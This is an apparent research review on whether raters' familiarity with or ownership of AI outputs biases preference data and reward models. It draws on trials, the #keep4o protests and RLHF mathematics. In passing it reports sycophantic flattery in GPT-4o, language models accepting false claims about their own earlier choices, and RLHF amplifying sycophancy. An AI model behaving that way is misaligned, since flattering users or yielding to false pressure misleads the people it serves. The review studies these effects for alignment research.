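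All these studies concern authorship. Guo, Burke and Griggs (2025), in *Exploring human-SAV interaction using large language models*, came closer to testing assignment. They instructed an AI assistant for a shared driverless car to make passengers feel that the car was their own. Fifty people tried four versions of the assistant in random order. They found the responses more positive from the version that combined this instruction with a human-like personality than from the standard version. But the instruction changed what the assistant wrote, so a feeling of ownership may not have caused the difference. Eight participants also said that knowing the car was shared made it harder to feel that it was theirs.

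### Does weak ownership mean a small bias?

Answering this requires measuring how strongly people feel that an AI output is theirs, then comparing their ratings of its quality with other people's ratings of the same output. None of these studies does both without a prize. Joshi and Vogel measured felt ownership in both of their papers, but they asked participants to rate their own performance, not the quality of the stories. In the first experiment, these self-ratings showed no meaningful trend, even though felt ownership more than tripled between the three-word prompt and unaided writing. This hints that felt ownership can change a lot without affecting people's judgment of the result, but the experiment had only 31 participants, and rating one's own performance is different from rating a story.

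In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults reflected in writing on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals, while the other half retyped three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. People who wrote their own goals rated their sense of ownership at 6.22 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.19 for those with AI-written goals. They also agreed more strongly that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (6.30 compared with 4.92).

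The two groups rated the clarity of their goals almost equally, at 6.07 for goals people wrote themselves and 6.18 for goals the AI wrote. But when four outside raters scored a sample of 90 goals on qualities such as how specific and measurable they were, they gave the AI's goals 4.29 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.06. People may overrate their own goals by enough to hide a large difference in quality.

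Participants may have rated the AI's goals lower without being biased. The clarity question asked them to rate the statement "I know what the goal specifically requires", and someone who writes "get fitter this year" may know exactly what they mean even if a stranger doesn't. They are also the best judge of whether a goal reflects what they want, so their lower ratings of the AI's goals may be accurate. Chi and colleagues found that differences in felt ownership statistically accounted for the difference in importance. But participants answered both sets of questions in one session, and a goal that didn't reflect what they wanted would naturally feel less like their own.

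The art competition suggests that people can favour an AI output even when they claim less authorship of it. Invested evaluators agreed less strongly that they were authors of their own images than that other people were authors of theirs (a difference of 0.65 points on the seven-point scale), yet they scored their own images 1.57 points higher. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want the benefits of authorship without the blame for problems such as copyright claims. Calling oneself the author of an image is different from feeling that it is "mine", and the prize could explain much of the difference in scores. Even so, an annotator who says that the AI did all the work could still be biased towards the result.

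## Does prior contact with a model raise its ratings?

Using a model every day could by itself raise the ratings a person gives it, whether or not they feel that its answers are theirs. In 1968, Zajonc proposed in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude to it. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing. They don't have to own it, use it or gain anything from it.

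*Mere Exposure*, a later review, reports that the effect is robust across cultures, species and types of stimuli, and can appear even when people are unaware of what they have seen. According to *Headlines win elections*, which tested the effect with fictitious news, about ten presentations reliably raise liking, but for some stimuli the effect reverses, especially after 30 or more. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions. Their ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odours rose, while their ratings of unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change.

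A chatbot rarely writes the same answer twice, but its regular users repeatedly encounter its style, such as an opening compliment or an offer of further help. Mere exposure might make them like that style more, but we can't reliably estimate how much from experiments with smells.

Contact and ownership can favour different answers. If an annotator spends equal time with two models but the client calls only one of them "your assistant", mere exposure should raise both models' ratings about equally, while an ownership effect would raise only that one's. If the annotator had instead spent a month reading a competitor's answers, mere exposure would favour the competitor. The two effects are harder to separate in everyday use, because familiarity is one reason people feel that something is "mine".

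Prior contact may also raise ratings because users learn about the model. After 50 questions, a user has a fair idea of what it does well, and may rate it higher because it has turned out better than expected. A developer would have no reason to correct for an increase of this kind.

### Four weeks with one version of a model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how ratings change with contact. Each person talked to only one model, unlike in the two PRISM studies, which Hannah Kirk also led.

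The team modified Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding the vector at full strength made the model seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have had its own experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team used five versions: the unmodified model, and one at full and one at half strength in each direction.

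The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person to one version. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In total, 1,996 people had at least one conversation, about 400 per version, and 91% of them stayed to the end. After each conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, so they had as little at stake as most annotators.

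In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 3 points (0.17 a session), while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by nearly 4 (0.19 a session).

These changes almost cancel out, so contact did not raise ratings in general. If mere exposure had worked the same way for every version, the relationship-seeking ones should have gained too. One possible explanation is that people warm to a plain style and tire of an intense one. This would partly resemble the odour results, where neutral odours gained appeal but very pleasant ones neither gained nor lost any.

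Participants may also have started to use the scale differently. Since each of them saw only one version, by the third week they may have been comparing each conversation with the previous day's. An average day with a cold model would then score about the same as an average day with a warm one, even if people would still have preferred the warm one in a side-by-side comparison.

Contact had much less effect on judgments of helpfulness. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions scored 0.2 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones, a difference well within chance, and the gap stayed broadly stable. However, helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points a session in personal conversations compared with political ones, or about 5 points over the month. Whether the model remembered earlier conversations made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings.

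The helpfulness ratings stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring because developers often ask annotators which answer is more helpful. But raters who are new to a model aren't a neutral standard either, since newcomers in this trial were the most impressed by a style that lost some of its appeal within a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers typically train on short-term preferences, which overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

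### Attachment can grow while liking falls

Each Friday, participants also answered questions about their attachment to the model. The first column of numbers below compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month.

| Measure (0–100) | Difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
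| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | The lead of personal over political conversations grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | The lead of personal over political conversations grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points |

So people using the relationship-seeking versions became sadder to finish their conversations even as they found them less engaging. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", which psychologists also study in addiction. Like an owner's high asking price, users' distress at losing a model is therefore a poor guide to how good they think it is.

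The sadness has other possible causes. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model and a paid task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed.

The pattern was far from universal. From each participant's trend, the researchers estimated that 45% came to like and want the model more, 18% came to like and want it less, 14% liked it more but wanted it less, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less. Liking therefore rose at least slightly for 59%. The group that wanted the model more but liked it less was larger among people with relationship-seeking versions, by about one extra person in every 23.

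Because people can misreport their feelings, the team also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the model before its servers shut down. Saying goodbye took a little time and earned nothing, but 44% did it. On average, the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

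The researchers compared this with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to a model in only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be fonder of chatbots.

The single-session group came back a month later to answer questions about their wellbeing, their beliefs about AI and their interest in AI companionship, but they did not rate the model again. This group therefore can't be used to test whether ratings would have drifted in the same way without the daily contact.

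### Five days of advice from a chatbot

Google DeepMind's shorter trial found more uniformly positive changes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that remembered previous conversations, one given a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

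The table shows how ratings changed with each session. The last column gives that change divided by the variation the statistical model did not explain, which is mainly day-to-day variation in each person's ratings.

| Measure | Change per session | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth or intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | 0.12 |
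| Willingness to act on the advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of the chatbot's behaviour | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Between the first day and the fifth, closeness rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. That is probably about a third of a standard deviation when measured against differences between people, which are much larger than one person's daily ups and downs. The average mere ownership effect in the meta-analysis, measured the same way, was 0.57 standard deviations.

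Participants rated their closeness to the chatbot by choosing from seven pictures of two circles, labelled "Self" and "Other", which overlapped to different degrees. If ownership raises ratings by linking an object with the self, this scale comes close to measuring that link. Reported closeness increased over five days even though nobody had told participants that the chatbot was theirs. The trial didn't test whether this increase caused the higher ratings of competence and usefulness.

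Personalisation did not detectably change the rise in closeness, competence or usefulness. The chatbot without personalisation started afresh each day, so it can't have gained by learning what suited its users. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the rise mainly to repeated exposure.

That interpretation is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group that rated the chatbot again later without using it in between. The topic also changed every day. On the first day people described what they valued in a healthy relationship, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation, for which a chatbot's suggestions may be more useful. Participants may also have become better at asking for what they needed. Finally, about a tenth of the 1,107 people who completed the first session left before the end. If their ratings were rising less than other participants' ratings, the analysis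 would overstate the average increase.

The two trials had different results for personal conversations. Ratings of usefulness rose over five days in Google DeepMind's trial, whereas ratings of helpfulness fell over four weeks, relative to political conversations, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trials used different models, and Google DeepMind's participants had a new task every day. Another possible explanation is that ratings rise in the first week and fall later. The analysis of the longer trial assumed a steady change from session to session, so it could have missed an early rise.

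### Would the rise affect a comparison?

Neither trial included a blind comparison in which people with and without prior contact rated the same answers against a rival model's. The rival matters because if a week with one chatbot raises a person's ratings of every chatbot equally, it won't change which answers they choose.

Some of the change probably extends to other chatbots. After Google DeepMind's trial, participants were more willing to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from AI, and to share intimate information with it. These statements were about AI in general, so participants seem to have become more favourable towards more than the chatbot they had used. However, entrants in the AI art competition did not clearly rate the quality of strangers' pictures higher.

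The answers have to be the same because each participant's conversations changed from day to day, so a higher rating on day five may reflect a better conversation. Hiding the model's name matters because participants in both trials knew they were returning to the same chatbot, so their ratings could reflect what they already thought of it as well as the text in front of them.

Without such an experiment, comparing people who already know a product with people who don't can't easily show whether familiarity increases liking. In *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of brands, familiarity and liking had a correlation of 0.73, which *BRAND* cites as support for mere exposure. But people also buy more of what they like, and successful companies can afford more advertising, so the correlation would probably be high even if exposure had no effect on liking.

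### The protests over GPT-4o

The same problem affects the most visible case of loyalty to a model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

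*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people described it as a friend or companion, and a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them, and one called it a partner in their creative business.

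This sounds like psychological ownership. The protesters had invested effort in the model and knew it intimately, and they resisted losing it.

But the posts are weak evidence that familiarity raised anyone's opinion of GPT-4o's answers. They came from only 381 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and people with no strong feelings had little reason to post. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience. Wu collected a far larger set of 61,846 posts, which ran until March 2026, but these also came only from people who used the hashtag, so they don't show what other users thought.

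Many complaints were about how OpenAI had handled the change. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that removing this choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary from launch week, Zvi Mowshowitz blames inflated expectations, the removal of older models without warning and GPT-5's off-putting default personality, among other things. People who had used GPT-4o only briefly could have been angry about all of these.

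Experienced users also had practical reasons to prefer the old model. Prompts someone had spent a year refining for GPT-4o might work less well with GPT-5, so a low rating of GPT-5 would be accurate for that person but not for a newcomer.

### Did GPT-5 really write differently?

The protests would be much better evidence of a bias if the two models had written almost identical answers. But OpenAI changed the style on purpose, so users who missed the old model's warmth were noticing a real difference. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* reports that the company cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6% and made the new model less effusive, with fewer emojis.

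Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, dispute part of this. They ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each. An AI judge then scored every response from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70).

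This doesn't show that users imagined the loss of warmth. Every model was instructed to be warm, which would tend to hide differences in their default warmth. All the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the main GPT-5. The judge was part of an evaluation system made by the authors' company. Still, the differences in crisis recognition and advice are further reasons why people might have preferred one model on its merits.

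Some of the early hostility to GPT-5 may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar, cooler style. In the four-week trial, ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions began low and rose steadily, so GPT-5's ratings might also have risen as people got used to it. The continuing #keep4o posts don't show whether this happened, because people who came to like GPT-5 probably stopped posting, and OpenAI had meanwhile promised to make the model warmer.

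### What happened when people didn't know which was which?

Blind tests can show whether people prefer a model's answers when they don't see its name. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran one with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on a topic such as casual conversation, venting or sensitive life advice, then compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5 under randomly ordered labels. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, and the rest were ties.

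This gap is too small to show the "clear preference" for GPT-4o that Surge AI reports. If the models were equally popular, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight, even if all 850 conversations were independent. They were not, since many evaluators must have contributed more than one.

The evaluators flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5. They thought GPT-4o sounded less robotic, although they flagged more than half of each model's responses for sounding robotic. Some complained about GPT-4o's flattery, while one felt they were talking to a friend who understood their emotional state. These judgments could come from taste alone. Surge AI doesn't report which model the evaluators had used before, so its results can't show whether GPT-4o's regular users were more likely to choose it.

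Results from an anonymous developer's website leaned the other way. Visitors chose between pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 for five, ten or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had favoured. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. These people had chosen both to take the test and to publish their results. GPT-4o devotees who found that they preferred GPT-5 might have kept quiet, or might have posted the result because it amused them.

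People may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden. The developer instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This made the models harder to identify but removed much of what people said they missed. Surge AI left the models' usual styles intact, so someone who had used GPT-4o for a year could probably have recognised its emojis.

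The two tests therefore measured somewhat different things, and neither found more than a small lead. The even split doesn't rule out a familiarity bias, because long-standing users of GPT-4o could have favoured it strongly while others leaned towards GPT-5. Recording each voter's history would reveal such a pattern, but it wouldn't show that using GPT-4o had caused the preference. People chose how much to use GPT-4o, and those who enjoyed its warmth from the start probably used it most.

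## When would the bias reach the reward model?

Suppose that a tie does make raters favour an output. Whether a reward model learns this bias depends on which raters judge which outputs, and a small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows how. In the standard version, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equal the difference between their scores. With ties, they become

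$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = r_A - r_B + b(t_A - t_B)$$

Here $t_A$ is 1 if the rater has a tie to A and 0 if not, $t_B$ is defined the same way for B, and $b$ is the tie's strength.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes a version for sport with a similar term, in which the home team's log-odds of winning are the difference in merit plus a constant for playing at home. A rater's tie to an output resembles a home advantage, except that it depends on who is judging.

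When a rater has a tie to both responses, $t_A - t_B = 1 - 1 = 0$, and $b$ disappears. This happens when the rater wrote the prompt that both responses answer, or regularly uses the product that produced both. Their choices reflect the same difference in scores as those of a rater with no tie to either.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that B is truly better than A by 0.5 and $b$ is 0.8. Raters with no tie choose B 62.2% of the time. For a rater with a tie to A, the log-odds of choosing B are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, or a 42.6% chance. For a rater with a tie to B, they are 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, or a 78.6% chance. A developer who doesn't know about the ties pools all the choices and fits a single gap between A's and B's scores.

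| Who has a tie | How often B wins | Fitted gap in B's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or everybody to both | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| Half to A, half to B | 60.6% | 0.43 |
| Half to A, half to neither | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| Everybody to A | 42.6% | −0.30 |

Lopsided ties nearly erase the difference between the responses, while balanced ties only shrink it. They shrink it because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so a tie to B raises B's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, but a tie to A lowers it by 20. Once more than about 62% of raters have a tie to A and the others have none, A gets the higher score despite being the worse response.

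A strength of 0.8 is probably high. In Białek and colleagues' meta-analysis, an owner's rating would be higher than a non-owner's 66% of the time. If a tie to one of two equally good answers made raters choose it that often, $b$ would be about 0.65, and no experiment has shown that the effect is as strong for AI text. With $b$ at 0.3, the lopsided ties in the third row of the table would reduce the gap only from 0.50 to 0.35.

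Developers already balance a different bias, favouring whichever response comes first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) adds a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model and randomises the order. An item that appears in 40 comparisons then comes first in half of them, give or take about 8 percentage points. The strength of the position bias varied with the feature being judged, but allowing for this variation shifted the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread.

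Raters' ties to responses would also be harmless if each response received them equally often. But ordinary data collection doesn't randomise these ties, and they are unevenly distributed if they usually go with the edited answer or the familiar model.

### When a shared tie does not cancel

The cancellation assumes that a tie adds the same amount to both responses. An experiment with a simulated self-driving car suggests it might not. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) randomly assigned people to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then gave their preferences between 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed legal driving along the same route, with the car driving faster in one clip and leaving more room for error in the other.

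After inattentive participants were removed and the groups balanced, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

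Both clips showed the same car, so a general liking or dislike of it would have cancelled out. Instead, participants' beliefs about the car changed how they judged a risky manoeuvre. The experiment concerned competence rather than ownership, but a tie to an assistant could work the same way. An annotator who trusts "their" assistant might prefer its confident answer to its hedged one, while an annotator with no such tie might prefer the hedged one. The reward model could therefore learn to favour confidence even though both answers came from the same assistant.

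The team also trained agents in a simple simulated world, using artificial labels. An agent that always carried out its chosen moves earned an average return of 7.92 with labels based on that behaviour, but 3.49 with labels based on the false assumption that it would move at random a tenth of the time. Mistaken beliefs about an agent can therefore affect what it learns, at least in a simulation.

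### What can the reward model learn from text?

A reward model's input doesn't identify the rater, so the model can't learn that a particular person has used A every day for a year. It can learn the bias only through features of the text that correlate with the rater's connection to A.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for such missing information, which affects people's judgments but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the others. If the hidden influence varies in the same way for every response, this ranking normally matches a ranking by people's average liking. Balanced ties roughly meet that condition, unlike lopsided ones. The proofs assume unlimited data in which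 every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

Raters' favouritism can bias the reward model when the answers they favour share a feature that appears in the text. Suppose most raters have spent a year using one model, which always opens with a one-line summary. If they favour its answers, answers with these summaries will win more often than their quality warrants, and the reward model may learn to give a higher score to any answer that opens with one, whichever model wrote it. If a developer instead attaches the label "your assistant" to one of two answers at random, any favouritism mostly adds noise, because the label isn't in the text that the reward model receives and isn't correlated with any particular wording.

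Chatbots' styles are distinctive enough that a reward model could learn to favour one of them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences lay largely in word choice and persisted even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. These results don't show that human raters can recognise the chatbots equally well.

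*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models respond to style. For 4,800 responses, the study measured how much more likely each of ten language models was to produce a given response than the other models were, then compared these figures with the scores from five reward models. On average the correlations were weak, at about 0.1, or around 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. But each reward model favoured or penalised the style of particular language models more strongly, with positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

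The team suggests that reward models may favour styles that are familiar from their training data. That is plausible, but this familiarity differs from a rater's. The analysis also didn't hold quality constant, so a style could score highly because the models that use it give better answers.

Other research shows that such preferences need not come from raters. A developer usually builds a reward model by adapting an existing language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that they ranked text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for positive words' tendency to be more common. The paper likens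 this to mere exposure, but the exposure would have to be the model's own training on text rather than a person's contact with an assistant. A reward model's preference for a familiar style is therefore poor evidence that its raters shared that preference.

### When raters write their own prompts

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a causal account of a further problem, which arises when raters write their own prompts. If developers assign prompts to raters at random, the people who judge one kind of answer are similar to those who judge another. If raters write their own, the two groups may differ. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model fitted to such data could learn to score jargon highly for everyone, even though the preference came from the experts.

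The experts in this example have different preferences from other people, and aren't biased towards their own work. But a developer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell their taste from favouritism, and either could produce a reward model that suits the wrong audience.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that no method can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If everyone who judges a model's answers already uses that model, the data contain no judgements of its style from people who don't use it, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

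When a prompt contains its writer's opinion, the reward model receives that opinion along with the answer, so it can learn directly to favour answers that agree with it. Fein and colleagues tested for this bias on questions for which each reward model gave its highest score to the right answer. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

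### Pooled ratings

Ratings on a scale behave differently from comparisons because generous raters never have to choose between two responses. Suppose model X's answers deserve 5.0 out of 7 and model Y's deserve 5.5. X's regular users rate only X and add 0.8 points because of their tie to it, while people with no tie rate only Y. X then averages 5.8 and Y 5.5, so the worse model scores higher.

Every rating from X's users contains the same bonus. The bonus cancels when the developer compares two of X's answers that the same person rated, but not when the developer compares X's ratings with the ratings other people gave Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to ratings by least squares, the usual method of predicting a number, learns the average across all the hidden influences, so it would also learn the average bonus.

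When ties are balanced, though, ratings do better than comparisons. If everybody rates both models, and half have a tie to X and half to Y, each average rises by 0.4 and the difference between them stays correct. Ratings are risky when most of the people judging a model chose it, as with Meta's hearts and much of the PRISM data.

### Choice blindness

In a conversation that continues from the rater's choice, the tie depends on the rater having chosen one answer and rejected another. But raters may have only a loose grip on which answer they chose. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone swaps a thing one chose for a thing one rejected. (This is not the Wu who collected the #keep4o posts.)

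Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from the data that Bai and colleagues had collected. For half the pairs, participants had to explain their choice on a page that was supposed to show only the response they had picked. For four of these pairs, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected, though some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it.

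One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That case was not typical, however. Wu used AI models to classify the explanations, then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation was based on | Number | Share |
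|---|---|---|
| The participant said the response was not the one they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, then, people remembered something about their original choice. Some of them may have noticed the swap but not bothered to complain. An annotation tool that keeps both responses on screen would also make a swap easier to spot.

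The swaps happened after participants had chosen, so they did not alter any preference labels, and normal annotation has no swaps. The 91% figure therefore doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable. The experiment tested attributed choices, not ownership. It didn't measure whether people liked an answer more after being told they had picked it, though 42 explanations defended an answer the person had just rejected. Wu also cites earlier research in which people who were led to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected carried that preference into later choices. If annotators do the same, they may favour the answer they believe they chose.

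Replacing people with AI judges does not solve the problem. Wu politely but falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the other response. Nine almost always corrected the claim, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the corrections apparently depended on the models being able to reread their earlier reasoning. When the first answer gave a choice without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter argued for the other response instead of misstating the model's choice, the median model conceded 91% of the time.

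### How much label error can a reward model absorb?

Wu then reversed a random share of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from the same source and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. Wu measured the reward signal as the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses in 8,552 other comparisons. In the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, this difference halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, while in the larger one, with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%.

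Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, would have given little warning. It is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

Random errors would have roughly this effect. If raters truly prefer B to A 73% of the time and 16% of the labels are then reversed, B still wins about 66% of the time. The gap between their fitted scores falls from 1 to about 0.65, but B still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Developers can compensate when scores are all too close together, so a smaller reward signal is a less serious problem than scores in the wrong order, which they can't compensate for.

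Random errors resemble balanced ties, which also pull scores together without favouring either side. Lopsided ties do more damage per choice they affect. In the worked example, giving half the raters a tie to A lowered B's share of wins from 62.2% to 52.4%. The ties changed only about one choice in ten, fewer than either of Wu's thresholds (16% and 33%), but removed four-fifths of B's lead. Those thresholds therefore don't show how much ownership bias a reward model can tolerate.

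Another of Wu's tests better resembles the likely effect of a tie. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest differences in score nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. A tie also mainly affects close comparisons. With $b$ at 0.8, a tie to the worse response lowers the better response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points if the true gap is 0.1, but by only 5 points if the gap is 3. The test was harsher than any plausible tie, though, because it reversed every comparison it selected.

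Wu also used a damaged reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, as a developer might, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on undamaged labels. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about preferences in the data, the top-scoring response was no better than one picked at random. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

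### Rare but consistent biases

Random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent bias does not, and a reward model can learn it from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took preference data and removed every response containing the format they were testing. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list or bold text, and labelled that one as better.

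On pairs of responses that again differed only in format, adding 0.7% of such data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14% raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

This is good evidence that a bias need not be common to affect a reward model. But the experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, because nothing else in the data contradicted the added examples and the answers in each one differed only in format. In real preference data, the familiar model's answers would differ from the others in many ways, and some raters would prefer the unfamiliar style. A bias from raters' ties to a model would probably need many more examples to have the same effect.

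Reward models can also appear to exaggerate the preferences in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used dataset. When only one response had a list or similar structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The team also made pairs of responses that differed mainly in structure, and the models they tested favoured the structured one 89.5% of the time.

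Some of this increase can occur without any error by the model. If people choose lists 65.5% of the time, a reward model that captures this rate perfectly will score the list higher in every pair that is otherwise identical. People in the study also liked structured answers in these artificial pairs, and the models' choices matched theirs more closely on structure than on any other feature. But the models erred on jargon and vagueness, where their choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time.

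The same arithmetic applies to ties. A slight preference among raters, say 52% to 48% in favour of the familiar style, becomes a small difference in scores that always favours that style. The harm depends on how hard the developer then trains the language model to obtain high scores.

### Amplification under optimisation

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this last step mathematically. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of another by a factor that depends on their scores:

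$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)} \times e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores and away from the original model.

Suppose the language model begins by producing A and B, the illustrative responses from earlier, equally often. With $\beta$ at 10, an unbiased reward model would make it produce B, the better response, 99.3% of the time. If half the raters had a tie to A and half had a tie to B, the figure would be 98.7%, so the bias would hardly matter. If half had a tie to A and the rest had none, it would be 72%. If all the raters had a tie to A, the model would produce B only 5% of the time, although 43% of their choices had favoured B.

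Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, but much of it holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a familiar style. Training makes the feature more common if responses that have it are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. It can't make a favoured style more common if the language model never uses that style or already uses it in every response.

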